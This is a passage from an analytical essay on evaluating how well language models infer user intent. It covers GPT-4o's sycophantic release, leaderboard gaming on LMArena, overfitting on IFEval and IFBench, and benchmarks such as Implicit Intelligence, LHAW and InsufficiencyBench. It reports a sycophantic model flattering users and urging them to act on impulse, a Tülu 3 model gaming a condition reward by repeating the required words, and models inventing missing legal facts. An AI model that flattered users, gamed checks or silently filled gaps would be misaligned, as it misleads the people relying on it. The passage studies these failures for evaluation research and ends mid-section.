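In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT‑4o that had become sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users at the expense of honest help. It flattered them, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April, three days after finishing the release.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company came to release a sycophantic model. OpenAI had added a reward to training based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thinks that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. A small number of users tried the new version before its release, and their ratings, habits and choices between answers shown side by side looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly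 off, but OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, and it chose to trust the users' reactions. It later called this choice "the wrong call".

The users did approve of the answers, but they voted before they could see how the advice turned out. Suppose the tenant writes a furious email, asks two models whether it is any good, and gets different answers. The first is that the email is powerful and she should send it. The second is that the insult in the second line could make the landlord less willing to pay. She may well vote for the first answer, because she is angry and wants support, and regret it a week later. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI said it had put too much weight on short-term feedback.

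The preference can persist after the problem is known. Surge AI, which sells human judgements of AI output, later had evaluators compare GPT‑4o with GPT‑5. Overall, they slightly preferred GPT‑4o, which Surge AI described as "a sycophantic friend", to GPT‑5, which it described as "a polite professional". If GPT‑5's restraint served some of those users' goals better, a win rate would have counted that improvement as a loss.

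### Choosing a version to please the voters

Developers can also use votes to decide which version of a model to release. Singh and colleagues examined about two million votes on the arena and found that Meta had tested 27 unnamed versions of its models there before it released Llama 4 in April 2025. The arena published scores only for versions that companies made public. Singh and colleagues argue that choosing a version by its score inflates ratings, because every score is partly luck and the highest of several probably reflects more good luck than bad.

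To show how developers can benefit from publishing only their best score, researchers entered two identical copies of one model, Aya‑Vision‑8B. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of roughly 20 points, so the difference could easily be chance. But a developer who could publish the higher of the two scores would gain about 6 points on average without improving the model. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097.

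Many of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which makes the Aya models and competes on the leaderboard. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that any company could test several versions and that the two copies' scores agreed within the margin of error. It also rejected the claim that private testing could add 100 points or more. That figure came from a simulation in which Singh and colleagues had chosen how widely the versions' scores varied. LMArena estimated that even 50 tests would add only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the gain would disappear as new votes came in.

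The arena is probably right that new votes reduce the effect of luck, but they don't undo the choice of a version that voters like for the wrong reasons. Willison was disappointed that the arena's first public response didn't address companies' ability to try dozens of versions and quietly discard all but the favourite. Meta went further by entering a special version of Llama 4 Maverick "to optimize for human preference", as the arena put it in a statement quoted by Willison (2025). That version did well. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, later said that the version released to the public had no such tuning and ranked lower. In November 2026, the public version ranked 260th.

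Training on the arena's data can have a similar effect. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of arena data in a model's training data from zero to 70 per cent, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from arena prompts, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. Its performance on other tasks improved little. The arena objected that ArenaHard uses a model judge rather than human voters, so the experiment can't show how much a model would gain on the real leaderboard.

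Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets companies test several unreleased versions of a model and receive the results privately. Arena marks a released model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. This deals with scores that are high by luck, but Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every version's result.

### From preference to intent

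Suppose only the newer of two models understands what the user wants in 14 of 100 requests. It wins those 14 votes and half of the other 86, for a win rate of 57 per cent. Now suppose both models understand all 100 requests equally well, but voters choose the newer one in the same 14 cases because it sounds kinder. The win rate is again 57 per cent. A high win rate is good evidence that people with similar requests will prefer the newer model's answers. To attribute the lead to better understanding, a tester also needs to know why voters chose those answers. Surge AI asked its evaluators to explain their choices in writing, which helps, although people may not know what swayed them.

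A vote also doesn't measure how much the difference between two answers matters. Suppose the newer model wins nine of the tenant's ten comparisons with a slightly nicer greeting and loses the tenth by leaving out the deadline. Its win rate is 90 per cent, but she might sensibly stay with the old model. An email can also win a comparison when both emails leave out the deadline.

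## Tests of instructions that are written out

A test of instruction following checks each answer against conditions stated in the prompt, rather than comparing two answers. A model's score depends on how often it meets those conditions, regardless of how well other models do.

### How a program grades an answer

Suppose the tenant asks for an email of exactly three sentences. A program can split the answer at every full stop, question mark and exclamation mark, and check that there are three pieces. This check costs almost nothing to run, and it always gives the same answer the same grade. But a simple program will count the full stop in "Mr. Berger" as the end of a sentence, so it may fail a correct email.

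In *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023), Zhou, Lu and colleagues introduced IFEval, which became the most popular test of this kind. They chose 25 types of condition that a short program can check, such as a minimum number of words, a required keyword or a ban on commas. They avoided requests like "write with a funny tone" because it is unclear what counts as success. To make the 541 prompts, they added one to three conditions to a basic task, used a language model to find illogical combinations and rephrase the rest, and then checked every prompt by hand.

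A program can misjudge even these conditions. If a user wants an email to end with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that sentence in bold, the formatting symbols can make a text search miss it. Zhou and colleagues therefore report a strict score and a loose one. For the loose score, the program also checks versions of the answer without the formatting symbols, the first line, the last line or any combination of these, and accepts the answer if any version passes. The loose score can be too generous, because deleting the first line may bring an overlong answer under its word limit.

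In one sample prompt, a user asks who built the first artificial ice rink and wants the answer in fewer than 487 words. The program checks only the length, so an answer naming the wrong person would pass.

### Counting conditions or whole prompts

A tester can measure the share of conditions that a model meets, or the share of prompts in which it meets every condition. On IFEval's strict scoring, GPT‑4 met 83.6 per cent of the conditions but met every condition in only 76.9 per cent of the prompts. The second figure is usually closer to what a user cares about, because one broken condition can make an answer useless.

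The gap between scores on single conditions and scores on whole prompts widens as prompts include more conditions. If a model meets each condition with probability *p*, and its failures are independent of one another, it meets all *n* conditions with probability *pⁿ*. A model that meets each of eight conditions 95 per cent of the time therefore meets all eight only about 66 per cent of the time. If *p* rises to 98 per cent, it meets all eight about 85 per cent of the time. The same improvement can thus be accurately described as small on single conditions or large on whole prompts.

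A model that misreads a prompt may fail several conditions in the same answer. For a given rate of failure on each condition, more answers are flawless when failures cluster in this way. If a model meets each of eight conditions 95 per cent of the time, the share of flawless answers could range from 60 per cent, if no answer contains two failures, to 95 per cent, if all the failures fall in the same answers.

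Neither way of counting shows which failures matter. Suppose the tenant asks for an email of under 80 words that includes the deadline. One model writes 84 words and includes the deadline, while another writes 70 and leaves it out. Each meets one of the two conditions and fails the prompt as a whole, but she could still send the first email. Some tests do rank the conditions. According to *LIFT* (2026), which introduces a newer test and compares it with earlier ones, CF-Bench scores answers to 1,000 Chinese prompts against checklists that give some requirements priority over others.

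### Practice on familiar conditions

By 2025 many leading models scored above 80 per cent on IFEval, even some very small ones. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) argued in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* that most models had overfitted to IFEval's 25 types of condition. Developers could easily generate training examples from the same list, and some described doing so.

Pyatkin and colleagues built IFBench, a test with 300 prompts and 58 new types of condition. They took the tasks from real conversations with chatbots and added one or two conditions to each, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. People checked that the task and the conditions were compatible. GPT‑4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet all scored below 50 per cent.

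The drop in scores from IFEval to IFBench reflects difficulty as well as overfitting, because Pyatkin and colleagues deliberately included difficult conditions in IFBench. Their training experiments give better evidence of overfitting. In one, they trained a model to stay under limits of 20 to 40 sentences and then tested it with limits of 1 to 20. They changed the ranges in other numerical conditions in the same way. The model did consistently worse than one trained on the range used in the test, so part of what it had learned was tied to the numbers it had practised on. In another experiment, adding more of IFEval's own conditions to the training data raised IFEval scores but made much less difference on IFBench.

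Training on a wide variety of other conditions raised the score of a small model, Tülu 3, from 25.5 to 44.6 per cent on IFBench, which tests unfamiliar conditions. So a higher score on familiar conditions can come from real progress, practice on the test's format or both, and testers need new conditions to tell which.

Frontier models have since improved a great deal. Ai2, the institute that helped create IFBench, published these scores in May 2026, from runs by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis:

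| Model | IFBench score |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 82.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 81.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 78.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 77.1% |
| GPT‑5.5 | 75.9% |
| GPT‑5.4 | 73.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude 4.5 Haiku | 54.3–58.6% |

These scores predate GPT‑6 and GPT‑6.2. GPT‑5.5's lead over GPT‑5.4 is only about six of the 300 prompts, so it is weak evidence that the newer model follows instructions better. The gap between the Claude models and the rest is far too large to dismiss that way. Yet Opus 4.7 was near the top of Artificial Analysis's index of overall ability, level with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis thinks developers invest more in coding and tool use, and that this rarely makes models better at following complex instructions.

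### Conditions that need a judge

Most of what people ask for is harder to check than a word count. If the tenant writes "keep it friendly but make clear that I'm serious", someone has to read the email to see whether it succeeds. Several tests therefore break a request into yes-or-no questions for a person or a model judge. LIFT describes two from 2024, InFoBench and ComplexBench. InFoBench divides 500 instructions into 2,250 such questions, including some about content. ComplexBench has 1,150 instructions written by people, with about four conditions each, and grades responses with a mixture of fixed rules and GPT‑4.

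Using a judge makes it possible to test conditions that matter more to users, but the score then also depends on the judge. FollowBench, for instance, adds conditions step by step, including ones about style and the situation described in the prompt. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) used a small model, GPT‑4o mini, to grade FollowBench responses. If a judge like that can't tell a firm tone from a rude one, the score won't reflect the difference.

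A test with more conditions isn't necessarily closer to real requests. MOSAIC, from 2026, has 4,000 prompts with up to 20 conditions each, but the conditions concern only the format, style or structure of the answer. It has no equivalent of "Keep the deadline", which is a condition about content. LIFT's own test includes conditions about content, and others that apply to only part of an answer. For example, the tenant might want the first paragraph to be formal and the rest to be warm.

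People also give instructions over several messages. In one version of IFBench, the model answers a request and the user then asks for a rewrite that meets a condition. One model that Pyatkin and colleagues trained scored 45.9 per cent when the task and the condition were in the same message and 71.7 per cent when the condition came in a later one. Another did slightly worse when the condition came later, so splitting a request doesn't always make it easier.

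MultiChallenge, which researchers at Scale AI published in 2025, tests models in longer conversations. They have to keep following an early instruction, use facts the user mentioned several messages ago, edit successive versions of a text and stay consistent with their own earlier answers. The best model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, succeeded in 41.4 per cent of cases. Using earlier facts comes closest to inferring intent. If the tenant mentions at the start that she hopes for a reference from Mr Berger and later asks for a firmer email, a good answer has to take the reference into account without a reminder.

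Meta's AdvancedIF, also from 2025, combines these approaches. It has more than 1,600 prompts with rubrics written by experts, and covers requests with many conditions, multi-turn conversations and instructions in the system prompt. Experts can include requirements that no simple program could check. But the rubrics mostly cover what the prompt or the conversation states, so a high score is only weak evidence that a model understands wishes the user never expressed.

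### OpenAI's figures for GPT‑6.2

In November 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT‑6.2 in ChatGPT had followed instructions on 78.1 per cent of particularly difficult prompts, against 62.5 per cent for GPT‑6. The failure rate therefore fell by about two-fifths, from 37.5 to 21.9 per cent. Tom's Guide attributes the figures to OpenAI's internal testing and gives neither the number of prompts nor the grading method.

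The missing details affect what the improvement means. TechRadar describes the figures as shares of prompts, which suggests that OpenAI counted an answer as a success only if it met every condition. If each prompt had two independent conditions, the success rate on each condition would have risen from 79 to 88 per cent. If each had eight, the rate would have risen from 94 to 97 per cent, and a user who gives one instruction at a time would hardly notice the difference.

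OpenAI chose prompts that were hard for its models, so the figures don't show how often either model fails in ordinary use. They could also exaggerate the gain if OpenAI collected prompts on which GPT‑6 had failed, perhaps by chance, and didn't run GPT‑6 on them again.

The comparison at least seems to involve models of the same class. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) state that paying users who chose GPT‑6 in October got GPT‑6 Sol, and GPT‑6.2 in ChatGPT is a version of GPT‑6.2 Sol. But users could choose how much GPT‑6 reasoned before it answered, so interpreting the gain would require knowing whether OpenAI tested both models at the same setting.

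Citing OpenAI's evaluation report, Clubic also says that GPT‑6.2 is better at following instructions for rewriting text and changing code. This result is more relevant to the tenant than a general score. But the model has become worse at following requests to depart from OpenAI's default behaviour. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) tests for a related weakness by checking whether models can follow instructions that contradict conventions they learned in training. A teacher needs a model that can do this if she wants a paragraph full of spelling mistakes for her pupils to correct. A test made up only of word limits and keywords would not detect this weakness.

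### How obedience can work against intent

A model can get better at following written instructions while getting worse at working out unwritten ones. The hypothetical model B from earlier keeps the tenant's deadline in 98 of 100 trials when she mentions it and in 85 when she doesn't. Suppose model C keeps it in all 100 trials when she mentions it but in only 40 when she doesn't. A test of written instructions would rank C first, but the tenant would be much better off with B because her actual prompt didn't mention the deadline.

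In its April 2025 prompting guide for GPT‑4.1, OpenAI told developers that the model followed instructions more literally than its predecessors, which had tended to infer intent more freely. A May 2025 entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describes GPT‑4.1 as better than GPT‑4o at following instructions precisely. Both descriptions can be true. A developer who had relied on the older models to fill gaps in her prompts might have found GPT‑4.1 less helpful until she rewrote them.

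Pyatkin and colleagues measured a similar conflict. They trained Tülu 3 by having it write many answers and rewarding those that a program found to meet the conditions added to the task. They then had GPT‑4.1 grade how well the model's answers dealt with the task itself, ignoring those conditions. The answers it wrote before the training got higher grades than those it wrote after.

An answer can meet every written condition without helping the user. In one extreme example, a flower shop sells 20 pots a day at a profit of 40 yuan each, and sells 25 more for every yuan it takes off the price. The user wants to know which price cut brings in the most profit. (It is 19.6 yuan, for a daily profit of 10,404 yuan.) The prompt also requires at least 972 words, four particular keywords, at least five uses of the word "interview" and at least six highlighted passages. The overtrained model only repeated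 the required words in bold, over and over.

To try to correct the problem, Pyatkin and colleagues kept the reward for meeting the conditions, but added 1 point when a second model rated the whole answer above a threshold and subtracted half a point when it didn't. The table compares the results on three tests, and higher scores are better on all of them. One of the tests, AlpacaEval 2, uses a model to rate answers to general requests.

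| Version of Tülu 3 | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the extra training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Rewarded only for meeting conditions | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Rewarded for conditions and general quality | 86.1 | 30.0 | 31.6 |

The combined reward restored most of the lost quality but removed most of the gain on unfamiliar conditions. A better mixture might well keep both. The experiment used a small model and one training method, and it doesn't measure intent inference directly, because a judge's general rating also depends on style and accuracy. But a developer who reported only the first two columns would have called the second model a clear improvement.

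Commercial models provide weaker evidence that following explicit instructions and understanding what users mean are separate abilities. Users praised Claude Opus 4.5 for grasping what they wanted, while later Claude models scored about 20 points below their rivals on IFBench. But the praise and the scores concern different models, some of the praise came from customers Anthropic had selected, and IFBench includes constraints few users care about, such as whether neighbouring words begin with the same letter.

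### The case for taking words literally

Defenders of these tests can reply that a model has to follow stated wishes before it can serve unstated ones. If the tenant writes "keep the 14 March deadline" and the model leaves the deadline out, guessing that she also wants a reference won't make up for it. A low score on ordinary, clearly stated conditions is therefore good evidence that a model will let people down, even though a high score doesn't show that it understands them.

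Literal reading also gives users control, because they can add whatever the model missed to the prompt and expect it to work. According to OpenAI's guide for GPT‑4.1, one clear sentence is almost always enough to correct unexpected behavior. A model that overrides the user's words based on its own guess about what they want is harder to correct, because it may override the correction too. Control matters especially to a company that sends the same prompt thousands of times and needs similar results each time.

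But a user can add a missing instruction only if she knows it is missing. A programmer who tests her prompt on a hundred examples will probably notice the omission. The tenant sends only one email, and if she doesn't notice that the deadline is gone, she won't ask the model to put it back. Literal models therefore suit people who can specify what they want and check the result, while others depend more on the model to infer what they left out.

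Even a detailed prompt leaves the model to infer some of what the user means. In Tom's Guide, Caswell suggests trying GPT‑6.2 with a request to edit a text for clarity. The model must leave the opening and closing sentences exactly as they are and must not "rewrite sentences that already work". A program can easily check the first condition. To follow the second, the model has to decide which sentences work, which depends on what the writer is trying to achieve.

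A model can sometimes follow an instruction exactly and still act on what it infers the user wants. Suppose the tenant tells the model to leave her closing sentence unchanged, and that sentence contains the draft's mistaken date of 15 March. A purely literal model would leave the wrong date without comment, and an overconfident one would change it without telling her. The best response is probably to leave the sentence alone and point out the mistake below the email. A program that checked whether the closing sentence had changed would pass this response with or without the warning, so the test would need a second criterion to reward the warning.

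## Tests of requests that leave something out

A test of unstated wishes has to leave something out of the prompt, but the tester still needs to know what a good answer would contain. One way is to write a natural request and decide in advance what the user would expect. For the tenant's email, the prompt would be "Can you shorten this email to my landlord?" and the rubric would require the deadline. The other way is to start from a complete request, such as "Shorten this to under 80 words and keep the sentence with the 14 March deadline", and delete the instruction about the deadline.

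Requests written from scratch sound more natural, but their hidden requirements may be wrong if the tester misjudges what users expect. When the tester deletes part of a complete request, they know exactly what is missing and can run the complete version to check that the model has the necessary skill. But the deletion may turn the request into a different one. If the tester deletes "to under 80 words" from a request about an email, a model that writes 120 words has still followed the shortened request, and it would be unfair to call that a misunderstanding.

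### When to guess and when to ask

A model can infer what a request leaves out or ask the user about it. Inferring may involve searching the user's files or settings, since many models now work as agents, which can use such tools while carrying out tasks over many steps.

Suppose a wrong guess would waste 30 minutes of the tenant's time and answering a question would take her 2. If the model is 80 per cent sure, guessing wastes 6 minutes on average, so it should ask; if it is 95 per cent sure, guessing wastes 1.5 minutes on average, so it should guess. When the model is right with probability *p*, guessing wastes an average of 30 × (1 − *p*) minutes, so asking is better whenever *p* is below about 93 per cent. In the block-building game, where the loss from a question was larger relative to the loss from a mistake, the threshold was 75 per cent.

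This only works if the model's confidence is accurate. A model that is 95 per cent sure but right only 80 per cent of the time will guess when it should ask. A model can also reduce the time lost to a wrong guess by stating its assumption. If a note below the email lets the tenant fix the mistake in 5 minutes instead of 30, guessing when 80 per cent sure loses the tenant an expected 1 minute, which makes it better than asking.

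A test that accepts only one of these responses can rank models in the wrong order. Imagine 200 incomplete requests. A guess is right 95 per cent of the time for the 100 with clearer context and 60 per cent of the time for the rest. The three models below guess equally well but differ in when they ask, and users always answer their questions correctly.

| When the model asks | Right without asking | Questions | Minutes lost |
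|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 155 | 0 | 1,350 |
| Always | 0 | 200 | 400 |
| Only when the context is unclear | 95 | 100 | 350 |

If nobody answers questions during the test, the model that never asks ranks first, although it wastes by far the most of its users' time. Rewarding questions instead puts the model that always asks first, even though half its questions were hardly worth asking. The third model ranks first only if the tester counts the time users lose both to mistakes and to answering questions. That time also varies between users. If each question took 10 minutes to answer, always asking would lose 2,000 minutes and be the worst of the three policies.

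### Requirements the user never mentions

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, tested 16 models on 205 scenarios in which a user gives a short request to an assistant on an iPhone. The literal request is easy to carry out, but a good response also has to meet a requirement that the user hasn't mentioned. The model can usually discover it by checking the phone's settings, calendar or files. The scenarios cover four kinds of requirement:

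| Kind | Scenarios | Example of a request | What the user leaves unsaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit reasoning | 70 | Turn on Do Not Disturb (during a medical appointment) | Emergency contacts may still need to get through |
| Catastrophic risk | 56 | Delete old documents to free up space | Keep active projects and files that have no backup |
| Privacy and security | 46 | Forward a project's emails to a new supplier | Take out internal comments about prices first |
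| Accessibility | 33 | Set up video calls with a grandmother (from a user with impaired vision) | Use larger text, high contrast and spoken guidance |

In one accessibility scenario, the user wants to listen to a podcast with a colleague, each using one of the colleague's AirPods. The phone starts out connected to the user's own AirPods. GPT‑5 listed the audio devices, paired the colleague's AirPods, checked which device was connected and switched to the colleague's pair. A literal model could have stopped there, but each listener might then have missed part of the podcast, because stereo recordings can send different sounds to each ear.

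GPT‑5 therefore checked the audio settings and found that Mono Audio, which plays the full sound in both earbuds, was off and that the balance was set far to the right. It turned Mono Audio on and centred the balance. In this scenario, changing the Mono Audio setting pauses the podcast, though the model isn't told this, so GPT‑5 finished by resuming playback.

The rubric had one criterion each for the connection, Mono Audio, the balance and the playback. GPT‑5 met all four. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter report that, across 11 models, 89 per cent turned on Mono Audio but only 11 per cent also centred the balance.

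To pass a scenario, a model had to meet every criterion. The best model overall, GPT‑5.2‑pro, passed 48.3 per cent of the scenarios and met an average of 72.7 per cent of the criteria in each. Claude Opus 4.5 passed 39.5 per cent of the scenarios and Gemini 3 Pro passed 38.5 per cent.

These figures don't show how often the models fail in ordinary use, because the scenarios are deliberately hard. A language model drafted them and kept revising them until another model failed. After human experts checked the results, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept only scenarios that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed completely, which excluded everyday requests that every model handles well.

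Comparisons between models are more informative, and this test includes several successive OpenAI models, all older than GPT‑6:

| Model | Scenarios passed | Average share of criteria met |
|---|---|---|
| GPT‑4.1 | 18.5% | 49.4% |
| GPT‑5 | 44.9% | 71.4% |
| GPT‑5.1 | 20.5% | 53.2% |
| GPT‑5.2 | 33.7% | 62.3% |
| GPT‑5.2‑pro | 48.3% | 72.7% |

GPT‑5 passed more than twice as many scenarios as GPT‑4.1, but GPT‑5.1 lost nearly all of that gain and GPT‑5.2 recovered about half of the loss. The pass rates have margins of error of five to seven points, so the fall from GPT‑5 to GPT‑5.1 can't be due to chance, though GPT‑5.2‑pro's small lead over GPT‑5 easily could be.

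The fall may partly reflect scenario selection and reasoning settings rather than worse inference. GPT‑5 was one of the models used to select the scenarios, and GPT‑5.1 isn't named among them. Since a scenario needed at least one complete pass to be included, the selection may have favoured scenarios that suited GPT‑5, though its failures also counted towards the selection. A higher reasoning setting might have helped GPT‑5.1, but Sirdeshmukh and Wetter don't report that comparison. With more reasoning, GPT‑5.2 gained only 1.4 points and GPT‑5 lost 3.4.

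Many models failed because they acted before checking the information available to them. In another scenario, a user asked for help with captions during a lecture, and most models turned on captions on the iPhone. Checking where the sound was going would have led them to an Apple TV in Room 204 with its own caption settings. Gemini 3 Flash checked and got it right. Such failures matter to users, but they may reflect a tendency to act too soon rather than a poor understanding of what people want.

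Other scenarios depend on knowing how iPhones work. In one, the device is set to Swahili, which its Live Captions feature doesn't support, and the model is supposed to choose British English for the captions because the user is in Kenya. A model could understand that the user wants readable captions and still not know which languages the feature offers. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter concede that this scenario may test knowledge of the phone.

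They also didn't let the models ask the user questions, because people often want an assistant to work without interrupting them. The score therefore measures how well a model infers what is missing and whether it investigates, but not whether it would have asked a useful question.

### Details deleted from complete tasks

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) deleted information from complete tasks in three existing tests of agents. MCP-Atlas tests the use of software tools, TheAgentCompany simulates office work, and SWE-Bench Pro tests code repair. The deletions produced 285 incomplete variants of tasks that can take dozens or even hundreds of steps.

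A language model first divided each task's instructions into small pieces of information. It estimated how harmful it would be to get each piece wrong and how easily an agent could guess it, so that the deletions could focus on important details that were hard to guess. Then it removed one or two pieces. In one task, for example, the agent had to use an attendance file and a list of salary rates "to calculate the total earnings for each employee". The incomplete version still named both files and the spreadsheet to create, but left out what to calculate.

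A deletion that looks serious on paper may turn out not to matter, so Pu and colleagues had agents attempt each variant several times. They sorted the variants by the results:

- If the agents never succeeded, the missing information was "outcome-critical".
- If they succeeded in some attempts but ended up with different results in others, the variant was "divergent".
- If they reliably succeeded anyway, the deletion was "benign".

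They also discarded variants that had become different but valid tasks. For example, deleting the age range from a request to find all users between 18 and 34 leaves a clear request to find all users. Of 233 variants made from the office tasks, 146 were outcome-critical, 54 were divergent, 15 were benign, and 18 had become new tasks.

The agents then attempted the final set with and without access to a simulated user that had the original instructions and could supply the missing details. The table shows the results for 100 tasks from MCP-Atlas. An agent passed a task if it succeeded in at least one of three attempts.

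| Model | Complete task | Incomplete, no questions | Incomplete, questions allowed | Attempts with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| GPT‑5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |

The three perfect scores reflect how Pu and colleagues chose the tasks, since they kept only those that all three models had solved at least once. The more informative result is that Opus 4.5 passed 14 per cent of the 50 outcome-critical variants without questions and 70 per cent with them. It could evidently do much of the work once it had the missing details, so a lack of skill explains only part of its low score.

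In the code repair tests, the ranking changed depending on whether the agents could ask questions. When they couldn't, Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first of four models with 79 per cent, 10 points ahead of GPT‑5.2. When they could, GPT‑5.2 rose to 91 per cent and Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 79. GPT‑5.2 asked questions in 81 per cent of its attempts, compared with 11 per cent for Sonnet 4.5. The better choice between the two therefore depends on whether engineers are available to answer questions, which they may not be if the agents run overnight.

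However, GPT‑5.2 often asked more than it needed to. On MCP-Atlas, it and Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 points from asking questions, but GPT‑5.2 asked more than twice as many. A model judge found excessive questions in 38 per cent of the attempts in which GPT‑5.2 asked any. Pu and colleagues observed that models that didn't tend to ask too much were much more likely to ask too little and proceed on wrong assumptions.

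Models can adjust how many questions they ask when told how available the user is. Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions in 300 attempts when its instructions described a user who was sitting and waiting to help, and 124 when they described a busy executive. The 142 extra questions raised its average progress on a task by about 9 percentage points. Over 300 attempts, that is equivalent to about 27 completed tasks, or roughly five extra questions per task gained. If a failed task took up 30 minutes of the user's time, the extra questions would save time overall at two minutes each but not at six.

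Pu and colleagues told the agents that the task might be missing critical information and that they should ask the user for it, which probably increased the number of questions. The tenant gives no such warning, because she doesn't know that her request is incomplete. The results are therefore better evidence of how well models use a chance to ask than of whether they would notice the gap by themselves.

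Vague wording may be even harder for a model to notice than a deletion. In a side experiment on the office tasks, Gemini 3 Flash passed 29.6 per cent of the variants with details deleted, but only 19.2 per cent of those where phrases such as "the file" replaced the details. Pu and colleagues suggest that a vague phrase encourages a confident wrong assumption, while a missing detail is more likely to prompt a question.

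Even with a helpful user, most models did worse than on the complete tasks. Part of the difficulty is finding the right question to ask. Li, Kim and Wang (2025) gave models logic and planning problems with missing information and a list of questions to choose from. Leading models picked the right question only 40 to 50 per cent of the time, and they struggled to do so even for problems they could solve when nothing was missing.

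Asking the user questions can also make the result worse. In *DRIFT-BENCH*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) introduced faults such as missing details and false assumptions into tasks that models had already shown they could solve. Conversations with a simulated user helped agents working in operating systems and databases, which the agents could inspect for themselves, but hurt agents working through online services whose inner workings were hidden. Bao and colleagues attribute the harm to context overload, meaning that the added conversation made it harder for the agents to use what they knew.

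LHAW doesn't compare successive versions of one model. Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 belong to the same generation, as do the two Gemini 3 models, so the differences between them can't show whether newer models handle missing information better.

### Needs that emerge over several conversations

In real use, some of the information missing from a request may be in an earlier conversation. *π-BENCH* (2026) tests this with 100 tasks for five simulated users: a researcher, a marketer, a law trainee, a pharmacist and a financier. Each user has 20 sessions with the agent, and some later tasks depend on preferences or decisions from earlier sessions. For instance, a user who chose a way of naming files in one session may expect the agent to use it in the next without being told again.

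Each task has several hidden needs. The agent can meet a need unprompted, ask about it, or leave the user to bring it up. The main score, called proactivity, gives equal credit for the first two. A separate score measures how much of the task the agent eventually completes.

Scoring proactivity and completion separately reveals extra work for the user that a test of the final result would miss. GPT‑5.4 scored 67.0 per cent on proactivity and Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 43.1. Their completion scores were much closer, at 65.6 and 61.6. Kimi K2.5 could complete much of the work, but the user had to tell it more about what they wanted.

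None of the nine models asked about many hidden needs. GPT‑5.4 met 57 per cent of them without being told and asked about 12 per cent, the most of any model. The user had to volunteer the remaining 31 per cent. The test gives equal credit for inferring a need and asking about it. This avoids penalising a model for a sensible question, but it also means that a model loses no credit for asking about something the user explained yesterday instead of remembering it.

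In *π-BENCH*, removing the earlier sessions on which a task depended lowered average proactivity by 9.5 points across three models, but completion by only 2.5. A difference in memory between two products could therefore be mistaken for a difference in how well they infer what users mean. The benchmark includes only one model from each family, so it can't show whether successive models have improved.

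### Code and legal questions

*ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) compares a model with its successor. It used GPT‑4o to write three incomplete versions of each of 750 programming problems, 2,250 in all: one with the goal removed, one with technical details removed, and one with a precise term replaced by a vague one. People checked these versions, and a scripted user answered the agents' questions.

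In a separate experiment, GPT‑4o wrote correct code for only 9 per cent of the problems when it had to guess the missing details, compared with 89 per cent after the gaps had been filled. Vague terms lowered its accuracy the most.

The test covers eleven coding agents, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder and the later Qwen3-Coder:

| Measure | Qwen2.5-Coder | Qwen3-Coder |
|---|---|---|
| Key points covered by its first questions | 85.5% | 81.6% |
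| Key points covered over a whole conversation | 54.4% | 66.8% |
| Missing details recovered by the end | 64.3% | 64.0% |
| Average turn in which it recovered a detail | 2.40 | 1.65 |

Qwen3-Coder recovered no more of the missing details than Qwen2.5-Coder, but it needed fewer turns. According to Li and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Coder tended to ask about one thing, wait for the answer and only then identify something else it needed. A programmer would probably find Qwen3-Coder less tiresome, an improvement that doesn't show up in the first questions or the number of details recovered. Speed alone can also mislead, because the older CodeLlama‑70B was slightly faster than Qwen3-Coder but recovered only 38.5 per cent of the details.

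In legal advice, a missing fact can change the answer completely. A tenant who asks how long her landlord can keep the deposit may not think to say where she lives, although the law differs from place to place. *InsufficiencyBench* (2026) has 58 base questions and 144 versions that lack an important fact. Practising attorneys annotated all 202 items, which cover 24 US jurisdictions.

The median recall of ten leading models was 0.44, so a typical model identified fewer than half of the missing facts. No model scored above 0.46 on F2, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines recall with precision (the share of reported gaps that are real) and gives more weight to recall. Some models hedged even when nothing was missing, while others invented the missing facts without saying so.

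*InsufficiencyBench* includes complete questions because a test with only incomplete ones would reward a model that asked for more information every time. It found no model that both handled missing information properly and answered complete questions directly. Its headline results cover the ten models as a group, so they don't show whether newer versions do better or worse than older ones.

Chinese researchers found a similar problem with legal questions from people without legal training. In *LexPilot* (2026), three advanced models told users in only 4.2 to 7.3 per cent of cases that essential details were missing, and went straight to predicting the verdict in 34.4 to 41.3 per cent. A person who receives a confident prediction has little reason to suspect that it depends on a fact she never gave.

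### When a new model fills the gaps differently

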